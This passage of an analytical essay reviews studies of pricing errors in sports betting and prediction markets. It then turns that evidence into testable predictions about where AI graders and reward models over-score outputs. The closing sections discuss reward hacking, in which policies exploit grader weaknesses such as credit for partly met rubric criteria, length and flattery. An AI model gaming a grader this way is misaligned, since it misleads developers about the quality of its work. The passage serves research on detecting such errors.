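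Bets on a whole season look more promising. Before the season starts, the bookmaker posts a number of wins for each team, and customers bet on whether the team will finish above or below it. In *Testing Profitability in the NBA Season Wins Total Betting Market*, Woodland and Woodland found profitable rules for both kinds of bet in professional basketball. Their earlier work on professional football found slightly larger pricing errors. They attribute the errors to bettors who put too much weight on a team's previous season and prefer strong teams.

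A careful forecaster would shrink a team's record from last season towards the league average. Bettors who skip this step rely too much on the single case, and a bookmaker who follows them will set numbers too high for last year's winners and too low for last year's losers. This is the opposite of the mistake that pooled pricing would produce, and correcting it requires more pooling.

The sample is also inevitably small, because a league of 30 teams produces only 30 such bets a year, or 300 in a decade. A rule that applied to a third of those 300 bets would have to win about 62 per cent of the time before anyone could confidently distinguish its win rate from the 52.4 per cent needed to break even. The profits in past data are real, but most of them may not carry over to the next season.

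Baumer and colleagues reproduce the bookmaker FanDuel's January 2023 odds on which team would win that year's basketball championship. Six weak teams all had decimal odds of 501, as though they had identical chances. The inverse odds on all 30 teams added up to 1.253, so FanDuel could expect to pay back only about 80 cents of each dollar, compared with 93 cents of each euro in the Tottenham match. FanDuel had probably not worked out which of the six teams had the best chance, but it had little reason to, because a margin that large can protect a bookmaker even when its prices are imprecise.

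None of these studies covers exact scores or one player's points, two other kinds of bet for which a bookmaker has little direct evidence.

### Unlikely outcomes on Kalshi

Exchange records allow a more direct test of volume, because they include every trade. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts that closed between 2021 and April 2025, on subjects from inflation to the Oscars. They took the last price before closing and, where possible, the price at 24-hour intervals up to ten days earlier. Each trade has a buyer of "yes" and a buyer of "no", and counting both sides gave 313,972 prices.

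Higher-priced contracts won more often, but cheap ones won less often than their prices implied. Buyers who paid 10 cents or less lost over 60 per cent of their money on average. Buyers who paid more than 50 cents made small gains, and above 70 cents the gains were statistically significant even after fees. The percentage losses are much larger than the gains because the same pricing error is a larger share of a lower price. If a 5-cent contract wins 3 per cent of the time, its buyer loses 40 per cent on average. The person on the other side pays 95 cents for a contract that wins 97 per cent of the time, and earns about 2 per cent on average.

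Returns also depended on who posted the offer. Takers, who accept a price someone else has posted, lost 31.46 per cent on the average contract, while makers, who post the offers, lost 9.64 per cent. Makers who paid 50 cents or more earned 2.6 per cent. Bürgi and colleagues can reproduce this pattern in a model where traders disagree modestly and overestimate small chances a little. In that model, the traders with the most extreme opinions are willing to accept a poor price at once instead of posting a better one and waiting.

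This bias favours whoever sells the longshot. Ordinary customers can do this on an exchange by buying "no", but usually cannot with a bookmaker. The reward is only a few per cent, however, and each rare loss takes the whole stake. The market makers that Bartlett and O'Hara studied profited from the same bias.

Bürgi and colleagues then divided the contracts into five equal groups by the total amount traded, and the bias appeared in every group. Calculating from their fitted lines gives a win rate for 5-cent contracts of about 2.8 per cent in the least-traded fifth and 3.5 per cent in the most-traded fifth. The average amount traded was nearly 200 times as large in the most-traded fifth, but the gap between price and win rate was only about a third smaller. Most of the improvement came between the least-traded fifth and the middle fifth, with little change after that.

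Contracts with larger individual trades were no better priced, and the group with the largest average trade had the steepest bias. In this sample, a contract's price predicts its pricing error better than its volume does. But the sample leaves out contracts with less than $1,000 of trading, so prices may be much worse in markets where almost nobody trades.

The bias varies between such exchanges and over time. Earlier research that Bürgi and colleagues cite found none on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange for election bets. On Kalshi, the bias was less than half as steep in early 2025 as in 2024, possibly because newer participants are correcting it.

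### Subject and attention

Some subjects may attract better-informed traders than others. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compares subjects using 64.7 million Kalshi trades up to the end of 2025 and 288.7 million trades from Polymarket, a similar exchange that runs on a blockchain. Le estimates a slope that works much like b in the football study. A slope above 1 means prices are too close to 50 cents, so favourites are too cheap and longshots too expensive, while a slope below 1 means prices are too extreme. The error in the table is the average gap between price and win rate, in cents, with large trades counting for more.

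| Subject on Kalshi | Trades in the median contract | Average error (cents) | Slope in the last hour | Slope over a month ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 127 | 11.7 | 1.34 | 1.73 |
| Sport | 76 | 0.8 | 1.10 | 1.74 |
| Weather | 74 | 1.6 | 0.69 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 60 | 2.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Finance | 38 | 1.6 | 0.96 | 1.20 |
| Cryptocurrency | 35 | 0.7 | 0.99 | 1.36 |

Pricing errors were by far the largest in politics, which had the most heavily traded contracts, and smallest in cryptocurrency, which had the least traded. A political contract priced at 70 cents a few days before settlement had about an 83 per cent chance of paying out. Polymarket's political prices were also too close to 50 cents, even though its political contracts were traded far more heavily than Kalshi's.

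Someone who bought political favourites would have done well on paper. But political contracts, unlike tennis matches, depend on one another. If one party does better than expected on election night, dozens of contracts on states, margins and totals move the same way, so thousands of prices may amount to only a few independent tests. Le's slopes for contracts on the American Electoral College ran from 1.53 to 2.87, and a different election result could have changed them greatly. On Kalshi, prices in large political trades were even more compressed than in single-contract trades, but this difference did not hold up on Polymarket once Le allowed for related trades.

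Other studies rank the subjects differently from Le. Becker's 2026 analysis of 72.1 million Kalshi trades reports larger errors in sport and entertainment than in finance. Le also found larger errors in entertainment than in finance, but ranked sport among the subjects with the smallest errors. Bürgi and colleagues found the strongest bias in cryptocurrency, where Le found the smallest errors, and the weakest in entertainment and politics.

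The choice of contracts explains some of this. Bürgi and colleagues left out markets that reset every hour, many of which concern cryptocurrency, and gave each contract's price equal weight. About two-thirds of their prices were at 10 cents or below or at 90 cents or above. Le dropped prices below 5 cents and above 95, where the longshot bias is strongest, and let large trades dominate the results. A subject's rank therefore depends heavily on which trades a study counts, so relying on any single list would be unwise.

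Markets that many people watch should also have fewer errors. Mancino, Sevim and colleagues (2026), in *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*, scored attention to Polymarket contracts by money traded, number of transactions and number of traders. They began with the 1,000 largest markets between January 2024 and March 2026, and could assess 679. They then checked whether the price a week before settlement was within 25 cents of the outcome, which is always 0 or 100 cents. In the top quarter of markets by attention, 19 of 171 (11%) failed this test, compared with 145 of the other 508 (29%).

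The test doesn't measure mispricing, so the gap between 11 and 29 per cent is weaker evidence for the effect of attention than it looks. Any contract priced between 25 and 75 cents fails, however accurate the price. A week before the 2024 American presidential election, "yes" on a Trump win traded at about 67 cents, so that contract was certain to fail whoever won. Contracts on the 2024 election made up 79 per cent of the money in the well-watched markets that failed, so those failures mostly reflect how hard the election was to call. The less-watched markets may have failed more often because more of them were still undecided. Even these were among the 1,000 largest on the exchange, so the study provides little evidence about neglected markets. It also doesn't identify any bet that a trader could have made at a profit.

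### Time left before settlement

Le found that prices in markets on most subjects are too close to 50 cents when settlement is far away. Le measured this with a calibration slope, which is above 1 when prices are too close to 50 cents. Averaged over subjects and trade sizes, the slope rose from 0.99 for trades in the last hour before settlement to 1.32 for trades made more than a month before it.

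This may be partly because traders' money is tied up until a contract settles, an explanation that Page and Clemen proposed for an earlier exchange. Suppose a contract is certain to fail but settles in a year, and money earns 5 per cent elsewhere. Nobody will pay more than about 95 cents for "no", so "yes" can stay at nearly 5 cents even though everyone knows it is worthless. The price overstates the probability, but a trader who corrected it would earn no more than the 5 per cent available elsewhere.

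In the last hour, by contrast, weather prices became too extreme, with a slope of 0.69. Going by the slope alone, a contract priced at 90 cents won only about 82 per cent of the time. Longshots were therefore too cheap, which favoured their buyers, but Le did not test whether anyone could have profited from this after fees.

In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) analysed 23 million Kalshi trades on professional basketball, baseball and ice hockey games from March to May 2026. Prices matched results well when between 30 minutes and four hours remained. In the last ten minutes they appeared badly wrong, and hockey teams priced between 10 and 40 cents almost never won. The distortion was largest in hockey, smaller in baseball and smallest in basketball.

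Moshrefi suggests that people holding losing bets buy the other side as insurance, but that would raise the leading team's price, which looked too low. A simpler possibility is that the pattern comes from grouping trades by when the game actually ended, which nobody knew at the time of the trade. A hockey team that is one goal behind must equalise before it can win, and this often sends the game into overtime. A trade made shortly before the equaliser then falls outside the last ten minutes. The ten-minute group therefore leaves out many comebacks, and trailing teams in it seem to have had no chance. A late rally can prolong a baseball game in the same way.

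Some of the effect may still be real. Bürgi and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Page, who found that prices for losing teams were too high in the final 15 minutes of games on the InTrade exchange. But a trader couldn't have used Moshrefi's figures directly, because buying the leader in the last ten minutes requires knowing that the game is about to end.

Other errors disappear quickly because anyone can see them. When two bookmakers disagree enough, a customer can back every outcome at the better of the two prices and make a guaranteed profit. Oikonomidis cites research by Marshall in which these opportunities lasted a median of 15.4 minutes. The favourite-longshot bias in his own data persisted across nine years. Bookmakers largely shared it, so comparing their prices would not have revealed it.

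### Combined bets

A parlay is a combined bet that wins only if every part, or leg, wins. If the legs are independent, the fair price is the product of their prices, so two legs at 60 cents make a bet worth 36 cents. The bookmaker's margin also compounds with each leg. At the 7 per cent margin on the Tottenham match, a five-leg bet would pay back about 70 cents per euro on average.

Moshrefi tested whether combined bets on Kalshi cost more than their legs (the individual bets) justified. The sample was 12,639 trades from 15 days in April and May 2026. Each trade combined legs from different games and took place in the period before the end when single bets were priced accurately. For combinations of two, three or four legs, the median price almost exactly matched the product of the legs' prices. It was 1 per cent too high for five legs, 7 per cent for eight, 22 per cent for ten and 31 per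 cent for eleven. There were fewer than 70 trades at each of the longest lengths, so those figures are rough.

The legs were accurately priced, so the extra cost came from combining them. Sellers may charge for the risk of misjudging the chance that every leg wins, or buyers may pay too much for a small chance of a large win. Rounding could also contribute. Eleven legs at 70 cents each multiply to just under 2 cents, and if a seller quotes in whole cents, going from 2 cents to 3 raises the price by 50%.

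Moshrefi also reports that combined bets priced at 30 cents won about 24 per cent of the time. That shortfall is much larger than the markup implies, since the average price over the whole sample was only about 3 per cent above the product of the legs' prices. A couple of surprising defeats could have produced most of the shortfall, because the sample covers only two weeks of games and thousands of combined bets can include the same popular team. The finding that the markup grows with the number of legs is more reliable because it doesn't depend on who won.

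Whatever its cause, the error favours the seller. A particular combined bet may never have occurred before, and the seller has priced it from more common cases. But the seller has also added a safety margin that grows with the number of uncertain parts, just as FanDuel protected itself on the six weak basketball teams.

### Better predictors than volume

An outcome's probability, as implied by its price, predicts mispricing more reliably than trading volume does. Longshots were overpriced in 13 of 22 football leagues, in all five of Kalshi's volume groups and in every year from 2021 to 2025. The tendency is strong, but the bias reversed for weather contracts near settlement and for underdogs in American football.

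Le calculated how much of the variation in slopes each feature accounts for. The time left before settlement explained 30 per cent by itself, the subject 15 per cent, and the combination of the two another 26. Trade size explained 3 per cent by itself and a further 13 through its effect in particular subjects, chiefly politics. These shares describe past data and overstate how well the model explains the slopes, since roughly half of the variation is statistical noise. Trade size is also different from total volume, which Bürgi and colleagues measured directly and found to have only a modest effect.

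Combined bets and season totals, which require the seller to judge many uncertain events at once, showed pricing errors that single games in the same sports did not. Bettors could profit from the errors in season totals and sellers from those in combined bets, so a bet's complexity suggests where an error may be but not who gains from it.

Differences between cases that share a price are the most specific predictor of mispricing, and the hardest to find. In the football data, the inequality of a league's teams explained the bias better than either the division or the margin. To discover this, someone had to suspect that strong teams in Greece and in Spain's second division were different bets at the same price, and then check their results separately. Counting bets could not have revealed it.

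## Tests of whether mispriced bets can be turned into profit

To profit from a bias found in old odds, a bettor must spot the error before the match and find a bookmaker who will still accept a bet at that price. Simulations on historical odds usually assume the bookmaker would have accepted the bet.

### Betting against the outlying bookmaker

Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, tested a betting strategy that requires no knowledge of football. They collected closing odds from 32 bookmakers for 479,440 games played in 818 leagues between January 2005 and June 2015. For each possible result, they averaged the odds across bookmakers and divided one by that average to get what they call the consensus probability. This is too high because the odds include the bookmakers' margin, but for a win by either team the excess was nearly constant at 3.5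 percentage points. After they corrected for it, the consensus probability matched the actual frequency of results almost perfectly.

Their rule was to bet on a result whenever

best odds on offer > 1 ÷ (consensus probability − 0.05)

Suppose the average odds on a home win are 2.00. The consensus probability is 50 per cent, and the true chance is about 46.6 per cent. Under the rule, the bettor needs odds above 1 ÷ 0.45, or 2.22, and at that price a one-dollar bet returns about $1.035 on average. The bettor assumes that most of the bookmakers are right and bets with the one that disagrees.

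Kaunitz and colleagues tested the rule in four stages with $50 bets, and compared it with random bets also made at the best odds available.

| Test | Bets | Return | Return on random bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing odds, 2005–2015 | 56,435 | 3.5% | −3.3% |
| Odds one to five hours before kick-off, September 2015 to February 2016 | 6,994 | 9.9% | 0.2% |
| Bets noted but not placed, 2016 | 407 | 5.5% | −0.7% (last two tests together) |
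| Real money, April to September 2016 | 265 | 8.5% | |

The ten-year result slightly overstates how well the rule works, because the researchers settled on 0.05 after trying values from 0.01 to 0.1 on the same games. Selection error also hurt the bettor here, because when one bookmaker disagreed with the others, the others were sometimes wrong. The chosen bets won 44.4 per cent of the time, against the 45.9 per cent implied by the consensus, a gap far too large to be luck over 56,435 bets. By a rough calculation, this cut the return from about 7 per cent to 3.5. In the second test, however, the chosen bets won slightly more often than the consensus implied.

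That second test was more realistic, because bettors can't reliably place a bet at the closing odds. The program could bet at any moment in a four-hour window, so it could take generous prices that disappeared before kick-off. This may be why the return was higher.

For the third test, the researchers checked each recommended price on the bookmaker's own website before recording the bet. About 30 per cent of the prices had already changed. They reran the simulation without a random 30 per cent of the games and still found a profit, but the prices that disappear first could easily be the most generous ones rather than a random sample.

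The 265 bets placed with real money made a profit of $957.50. Kaunitz and colleagues report this as a return of 8.5 per cent. It would be 7.2 per cent if every stake had been the full $50, and the difference may be because bookmakers limited some bets to smaller stakes. Either figure is weak evidence for the strategy, because at the odds the team usually took, luck typically moves the return on 265 bets by about 7 percentage points in either direction. Even with the 407 unplaced bets included, a random strategy had about a one in eleven chance of doing as well. If the true return was 6 per cent, the team would have needed around 1,500 bets to distinguish it from zero with reasonable confidence.

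Bookmakers began to inspect the researchers' bets by hand, refusing some and reducing others. Sportingbet limited one bet to $1.25 and Betway limited another to $10.45. The researchers stopped betting, partly because the bets that bookmakers still accepted in full were unlikely to be a fair sample of those the rule recommended. Another bookmaker, Doxxbet, later closed its website to customers while holding €90 of the researchers' money, roughly a tenth of their winnings.

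### Two kinds of averaging

This strategy relies on an average of up to 32 bookmakers' prices for the same match, as used by Kaunitz and colleagues. Each bookmaker makes some mistakes that the others don't, and those mistakes tend to cancel in the average. Pooled pricing is expected to cause errors because it averages over different matches or players, which hides real differences between them.

For example, if 32 bookmakers all compared the basketball player who had just joined the starting line-up with the whole league, and so set his line at 19.9 points, the consensus would also be 19.9. No bookmaker would stand out, so the rule would recommend no bet.

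The profits in this study are therefore evidence of isolated generous prices at single bookmakers, but little evidence about pooled pricing. Kaunitz and colleagues report one return for all 818 leagues together, so their results don't show whether the generous prices came from obscure divisions. Kaunitz and colleagues suggest that bookmakers offer such prices to attract customers or to balance the money on each side. Levitt's and Whelan's evidence against book-balancing makes attracting customers the more likely reason.

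### One wrong price in women's tennis

In *Betting on a buzz* (2023), Ramirez, Reade and Singleton looked for an error that bookmakers might share, and proposed that odds underrate tennis players who are attracting unusual interest. They measured interest by comparing a player's Wikipedia page views on the day before a match with her median over the past year. The day before a 2018 semi-final in Miami, Danielle Collins had 39,955 views against a median of 26.5, while her opponent, Jelena Ostapenko, had 39 against a median of 27. Collins lost the match, although in their fitted model a difference that large adds about six percentage points to a player's estimated chance of winning.

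One study fitted a model to women's tennis matches from 2016 to 2018, then simulated bets on matches from January 2019 to February 2020. Two versions of the betting strategy returned 17.3 and 28.8 per cent at the bookmaker Bet365's odds, compared with about 4 per cent in earlier tennis studies.

*Not feeling the buzz* (Clegg and Cartlidge, 2023) reproduced these results from the original data and found that both profits depended on a single bet on the match between Polona Hercog and Misaki Doi at the Miami Open in March 2019. The data listed Bet365's odds on Hercog as 5.50, although the best odds from any bookmaker were 2.10 and the average was 1.85. The 5.50 was almost certainly a recording error.

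The staking method made the error much more damaging. Ramirez and colleagues used the Kelly criterion, a formula that stakes more when the odds look more generous:

share of bankroll to stake = p − (1 − p) ÷ (odds − 1)

Here p is the bettor's estimate of the chance of winning, and the model's estimate for Hercog was roughly 0.5. At odds of 5.50, the formula gives a stake of 0.5 − 0.5 ÷ 4.5, or 39 per cent of the bankroll. At 2.10 the stake would have been about 5 per cent, and at 1.85 there would have been no bet. Hercog won, and without that bet the returns of 17.3 and 28.8 per cent become losses of 7.4 and 6.3 per cent.

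One strategy remained profitable after the correction, though its return fell from 29.4 per cent to 12.4 per cent on 262 bets. It bet only on close matches, in which the average odds implied that a player had a 40 to 60 per cent chance of winning. Random betting did as well in only 0.2 per cent of Clegg and Cartlidge's simulations. That figure overstates the evidence for the strategy, because Ramirez and colleagues tried several strategies and the best result may be partly due to luck.

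Clegg and Cartlidge then extended the test to August 2023 and found no profit after February 2020. The estimated effect of Wikipedia interest fell from 0.009 to 0.001, with a standard error of 0.004 each time. Bookmakers may have learnt to allow for the effect, or it may never have existed. The two estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect changed.

Ramirez and colleagues also found a 3 per cent return when they took the best odds from any bookmaker, a test that did not use the false Hercog price. But taking the best odds had already removed the bookmakers' margin. Bet365's inverse odds added up to about 1.065 on average, while the inverses of the best available odds added up to slightly less than 1. Clegg and Cartlidge point out that betting on unusually high odds can be profitable by itself, so Wikipedia may have contributed little to this return.

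A search for prices that look too generous will also find wrongly recorded prices, which may look like the best opportunities. Here a simple check would have caught the problem, since no bookmaker's odds can exceed the best odds in the market. The ten-year football simulation may have the same problem, because its rule selects prices that differ from the rest. Its fixed stakes limit the effect of any one false price, but the researchers checked prices on bookmakers' websites only in the last two tests. Similarly, when someone compares a grader with a stronger reference to find over-scored outputs, a mistake in the reference can look like a mistake in the grader.

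### Price gaps on Polymarket

Some pricing errors can be spotted without forecasting the result. On Polymarket, a "yes" and a "no" contract on the same question together pay $1, so a trader who buys both for 97 cents makes 3 cents whatever happens. This is called arbitrage. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) looked for it in more than 75 million snapshots of the offers on 173 NBA games played between 4 February and 4 March 2026.

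Across 3,042 markets, they found seven usable opportunities of this kind, all during play, with a median duration of 3.6 seconds. Their program checked each market only every 3.6 to 5.5 seconds, so it missed many shorter opportunities and could time the others only roughly. They excluded another 30 apparent opportunities that arose after games had ended, because the remaining offers were out of date and nobody could realistically trade on them.

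Gaps between related markets were more common. A team that wins by at least two points has also won the game, so a bet on the two-point win should never cost more than a bet on the win. When it does, a trader can buy one contract that pays $1 if the favourite wins and another that pays $1 unless the favourite wins by two or more. At least one of them will pay, and both will if the favourite wins by exactly one point. Cheng and colleagues found 290 usable gaps between markets on the winner and on the winning margin, mostly near the end of games, and none led to a double payout. The median gap lasted 16 seconds and offered a return of about 1 per cent.

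A trader who put up to $100 into each of the 290 opportunities would have made $559.59 in total. In 77 per cent of cases, the offers at the quoted price ran out before the trader could spend $100, and the average purchase was about 15 pairs of contracts. The calculation assumes that both purchases go through before either price moves.

These gaps were brief compared with arbitrage between bookmakers, which lasted a median of about 15 minutes in the older research that Oikonomidis cites. But prices can be consistent and still be wrong. If "yes" costs 60 cents and "no" costs 40, the prices add up to a dollar even if the true chance of "yes" is 70 per cent, so adding them up would not reveal the error.

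Errors of that kind may be hardly worth finding in a small market. The average market on who would win a game attracted $1.4 million of trading, while the average market on one player's performance attracted $253. A trader who made 10 per cent on every dollar traded would earn about $140,000 in the first market but only $25 in the second, too little to pay for much research into one player. However, a method that earned the same return in all 5,074 player markets could make about $128,000. Small markets are therefore poorly protected against a method that works in many of them. Similarly, varied training can favour a habit that works in many settings over a trick that works in only one.

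In *Beating the average*, Stömmer (2023) calculates a moderate but consistent profit from a German football pool in which players pay 50 cents an entry to predict 13 results. Legal limits on betting and the work of submitting entries keep the profit too small to live on.

### How bookmakers keep errors from becoming expensive

The margin is a bookmaker's first protection. At Bet365's average tennis odds, it made errors of less than about 6 per cent unprofitable to bet on. It is much less effective against customers who compare dozens of bookmakers, as the results of random bets at the best football odds show. Bookmakers can restrict those customers' accounts.

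The Gambling Commission collected figures from large online bookmakers on British accounts that were active in 2024. The bookmakers had restricted 643,779 of 14.9 million accounts, or 4.31 per cent, and about half of the restrictions included closing the account. Nearly six in ten of the customers whose maximum stake they reduced could bet less than a tenth of the normal limit. Such restrictions are legal in Britain, where bookmakers may refuse business for commercial reasons and the law does not protect successful bettors from discrimination.

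About 47 per cent of the restricted accounts were in profit, compared with 25 per cent of all active accounts. Bookmakers had therefore restricted roughly 8 per cent of profitable accounts and 3 per cent of losing ones. They presumably left most winners unrestricted because they judged that these customers were lucky or bet too little to matter.

Bookmakers appear to pay more attention to the prices a customer gets. In a staff analysis in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025), customers who consistently got better odds than the closing ones were more likely to have reduced betting limits, while those who didn't were more likely to have raised limits. Only 0.64 per cent of accounts had reduced limits in December 2024, but 70 per cent of those could stake less than a quarter of the usual amount. Most limits were the same six months later, even for customers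 whose record against the closing odds had changed substantially.

Since June 2026, bookmakers in Massachusetts have had to tell customers why they are limiting them. Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain* quotes a notice from the bookmaker DraftKings about activity "indicative of targeting perceived market inefficiency". According to Blockport's *Massachusetts requires sportsbooks to disclose betting limits*, BetMGM warned customers that betting on "low-volume or unusual markets" could lead to limits. The warning suggests BetMGM thinks its prices in those markets are vulnerable, though it may also be worried about customers with inside information. Bookmakers had told the regulator that they limited most of these customers for breaking rules rather than for winning, but Straight to the Point's *Take It To The Limit* reports that several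 of the customers denied doing what the notices described.

When a bookmaker restricts a customer, it stops its losses to that customer without correcting the price, and it can keep offering the same generous price to people who are unlikely to exploit it. An error in betting odds may therefore last because skilled bettors can stake so little on it.

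## What the betting evidence predicts about graders

The betting records suggest six predictions about where graders give overly high scores. They support the first, on transfer, fairly well. For the predictions about combination, extremes and cost, they show a similar pattern in prices, but the pattern may have causes that don't apply to graders. The predictions about staleness and settlement rest on analogy alone.

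### 1. Transfer

A grader's errors should be largest where it applies a rule learnt from common prompts to rare prompts for which the rule doesn't hold. Rarity alone is not enough to produce large errors. A request for a poem about an obscure village is rare, but the usual standards for a good poem still apply. When someone requests a message to read aloud, which is also rare, the grader would be wrong to reward citations as it usually does.

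Oikonomidis's football data point this way, since the bias followed how unequal a league's teams were and was no worse in lower divisions. Bookmakers have also priced a new situation well with almost no data. Before the Covid pandemic, playing at home was worth about a quarter of a goal. Whelan reports that when matches resumed without crowds, bookmakers' handicaps implied this advantage had halved, and later results showed they were right.

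They seem to have done worse with teams newly promoted to Germany's top division. These teams usually change many of their players, and *Betting market inefficiencies are short-lived in German professional football* (Deutscher, Frick and Ötting, 2018) found that backing them to win was profitable early in the season. That profit could have been due to chance. *Are Betting Markets Inefficient?* (Winkelmann, Ötting and colleagues, 2023), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, showed that statistically significant errors are likely to turn up in single seasons even if the market is efficient.

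A researcher could test the prediction on a grader by comparing equally rare kinds of prompt, some where the usual rule holds and some where it doesn't. The grader should over-score mainly in the second group. If it over-scores both groups equally, the prediction is wrong and rarity is the problem.

### 2. Combination

Graders are likely to give credit too easily for criteria with several parts. Suppose each part is present in 80 per cent of answers, and a rubric grader always credits a part that is present but also credits an absent part 10 per cent of the time. For a criterion with one part, the grader credits 82 per cent of answers, and 2.4 per cent of those credits are wrong. If a criterion has four independent parts and the grader checks each separately, it credits 0.82⁴, or 45 per cent, of answers, and 9.4 per cent of those credits are wrong.

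That is only arithmetic, and it would happen even with a careful grader. The further prediction is that a grader will credit a criterion more often when judging it as a whole than it will credit every part when asked about them one by one, because an answer that meets three parts out of four gives a good overall impression. Moshrefi made the same comparison between combined bets and their legs, and the typical markup grew by roughly 3 per cent with each extra leg. But sellers may have added that markup to protect themselves, a reason that doesn't apply to graders.

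The prediction fails if the two ways of asking give the same result regardless of the number of parts. A further test is whether policies exploit the weakness. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an exploitation rate as the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that the answer does not meet. If policies do exploit the weakness, this rate should be higher for criteria with more parts.

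### 3. Extremes

Scores should be least reliable among the highest-scoring outputs, because the grader has seen few examples of that quality. This matters even without training, when a developer samples many outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. With 64 samples, the chosen output has a 47 per cent chance of coming from the top 1 per cent of the grader's scores, while a check of 100 random outputs would include about one from that range.

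*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the result of such a choice depends only on how true quality changes with an output's rank. Extra samples never hurt if quality rises with rank all the way up, but enough of them will make the choice worse if quality falls near the top. Quality keeps rising with rank when the grader's errors are independent and normally distributed with constant variance. If the errors vary more for bad outputs than for good ones, the top ranks can fill with bad outputs.

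For example, suppose half of all outputs are good, with a true quality of 1, and the grader's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other half are bad, with a true quality of 0, and the errors on them have a standard deviation of 1.5. The grader scores a good output above a bad one 74 per cent of the time, and about two-thirds of the outputs that score above 1 are good. But a good output scores above 3 only if the error exceeds four standard deviations, while a bad one requires only two, so more than 99 per cent of outputs that score above 3 are bad.

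The corresponding betting result, the favourite-longshot bias, is well documented but matches only loosely. Whelan finds no such bias in betting on American basketball and baseball, and thinks bookmakers offer better odds on those sports to attract regular customers. If so, the bias has more to do with competition among bookmakers than with a shortage of examples.

The betting evidence predicts that true quality will level off or fall as a grader's scores approach the top. Finding that top scores are too high would not confirm this, because selection error alone would inflate them. If quality keeps rising all the way to the highest scores, the prediction is wrong for that grader. The prediction already looks too broad, since Gui and colleagues found that the top-scoring outputs were worse than average in only six of 65 pairings of a task with a reward model, and all six were in programming.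 Where it holds, the damage could be serious, since *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that accuracy among high-quality outputs governs the result of training.

### 4. Staleness

A reward model learns from comparisons between outputs that earlier models wrote. Training then moves the policy away from those outputs, so the grader scores text unlike anything in its data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, calls this mismatch a major bottleneck. A frozen grader's errors should therefore grow as the policy moves, and training the grader on comparisons of the policy's current outputs should reduce them.

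Betting odds are also less accurate when a match is further away, but only because some of the news hasn't come out yet. A frozen grader's information never changes, so the betting result doesn't support this prediction, which has to be justified by what is known about reward models.

If a grader is unreliable at extreme scores, its errors would also grow during training, because the policy's scores rise. To distinguish this from staleness, a researcher could take outputs that received the same score early and late in training and compare their quality using a stronger reference. If the late outputs are worse, that would suggest staleness. If the two sets are equally good, or if retraining the grader on fresh comparisons makes no difference, staleness is not the cause.

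### 5. No settlement

A grader's errors should last longest on tasks where nobody finds out whether the score was right. A developer can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, but seldom learns whether advice about a dispute with a landlord worked, so errors in scoring such advice should survive more revisions of the grader.

The profit on promoted German teams was temporary, as one would expect if bookmakers learnt from results, but the favourite-longshot bias lasted through nine years of football results. Settlement gives a bookmaker the chance to correct an error but does not force it to. Every bet in these records eventually settled, so the records can't show what happens to a price that nobody checks.

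A fairer test than counting known faults would take random outputs from both checked and unchecked tasks, compare the grader's scores with a stronger reference, and repeat this after the developer has revised the grader. The prediction is wrong if errors shrink as fast on the unchecked tasks as on the checked ones. Developers find faults where they look for them, so a count of known faults would make the best-checked tasks seem the worst.

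### 6. Cost

Bettors don't exploit an error in the odds if it is smaller than the margin. The KL penalty has no such threshold, so even slight over-scoring can affect training. This rules out the strict form of the analogy, which predicts that over-scoring has no effect when it is too small to outweigh the penalty.

A softer version may still hold. If all other outputs score the same, an over-scored kind of output comes to make up half of what the policy writes when

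over-scoring = β × ln((1 − q) ÷ q)

where q is its share in the starting model. With β at 0.1, an output that starts at 10 per cent needs to be over-scored by 0.22, and one that starts at 0.1 per cent by 0.69. An error of 0.02 makes an output only about 22 per cent more common relative to the others. Small errors should therefore have little effect, and rare outputs should need large ones.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test bed in which researchers plant known biases in a rubric grader. They could test the formula directly by varying the size of the planted errors and the value of β. The prediction fails if small errors spread as widely as large ones.

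It also fails if a grader occasionally gives enormous scores. Suppose the starting model writes a certain output once in a billion times, and the grader scores it 10,000. If the policy writes it once in a thousand times, the average score rises by 10, while the KL divergence, which β multiplies, rises by only about 0.013. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when such errors are common enough to make the error distribution heavy-tailed, a policy under a KL penalty can reach any score while being no better than the starting model. The reward models tested in the paper did not appear to have such errors, and a rubric with a fixed maximum score cannot have them.

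### The rival prediction

A different view is that the errors that matter most occur on ordinary prompts, which are common in the grader's training data. Annotators share certain tastes, and a reward model learns them. If annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 60 per cent of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the longer one a reward 0.4 higher. That advantage applies to every prompt where a longer answer is possible. More comparisons of the same kind would measure the annotators' taste more precisely but would not remove the advantage.

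The betting version of this argument is that popular demand distorts the prices of heavily traded bets, but the evidence for it is inconsistent. *Sentiment in the betting market on Spanish football* (Forrest and Simmons, 2008) found that people who backed the more popular club got better odds. *Sentiment Bias in National Basketball Association Betting* found the opposite in more than 32,000 American games, where bookmakers charged more for bets on popular home teams. *The profit-bias identity in sports betting* (Dmochowski, 2026) found that customers strongly preferred favourites in 1,139 baseball games, but detected no matching distortion in the odds.

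A bookmaker can decide whether to let customers' tastes affect a price, but a developer has to fit a reward model to annotators' decisions, which reflect their tastes. The rival prediction is therefore stronger for reward models than the betting evidence suggests. The survey of reward learning reports that reward models learn to favor length. For rubric graders, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness among the known exploits. The rival prediction hardly applies to test suites, because they don't reward length or flattery.

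If this prediction is right, most of the score a policy gains without a matching gain in quality will come from a few habits that appear on nearly all prompts, and correcting for length and flattery will remove most of that excess. The prediction is wrong if the excess comes mainly from unusual prompts or unusual kinds of output, or if almost all of it remains after the correction.

### A measure of exploitability

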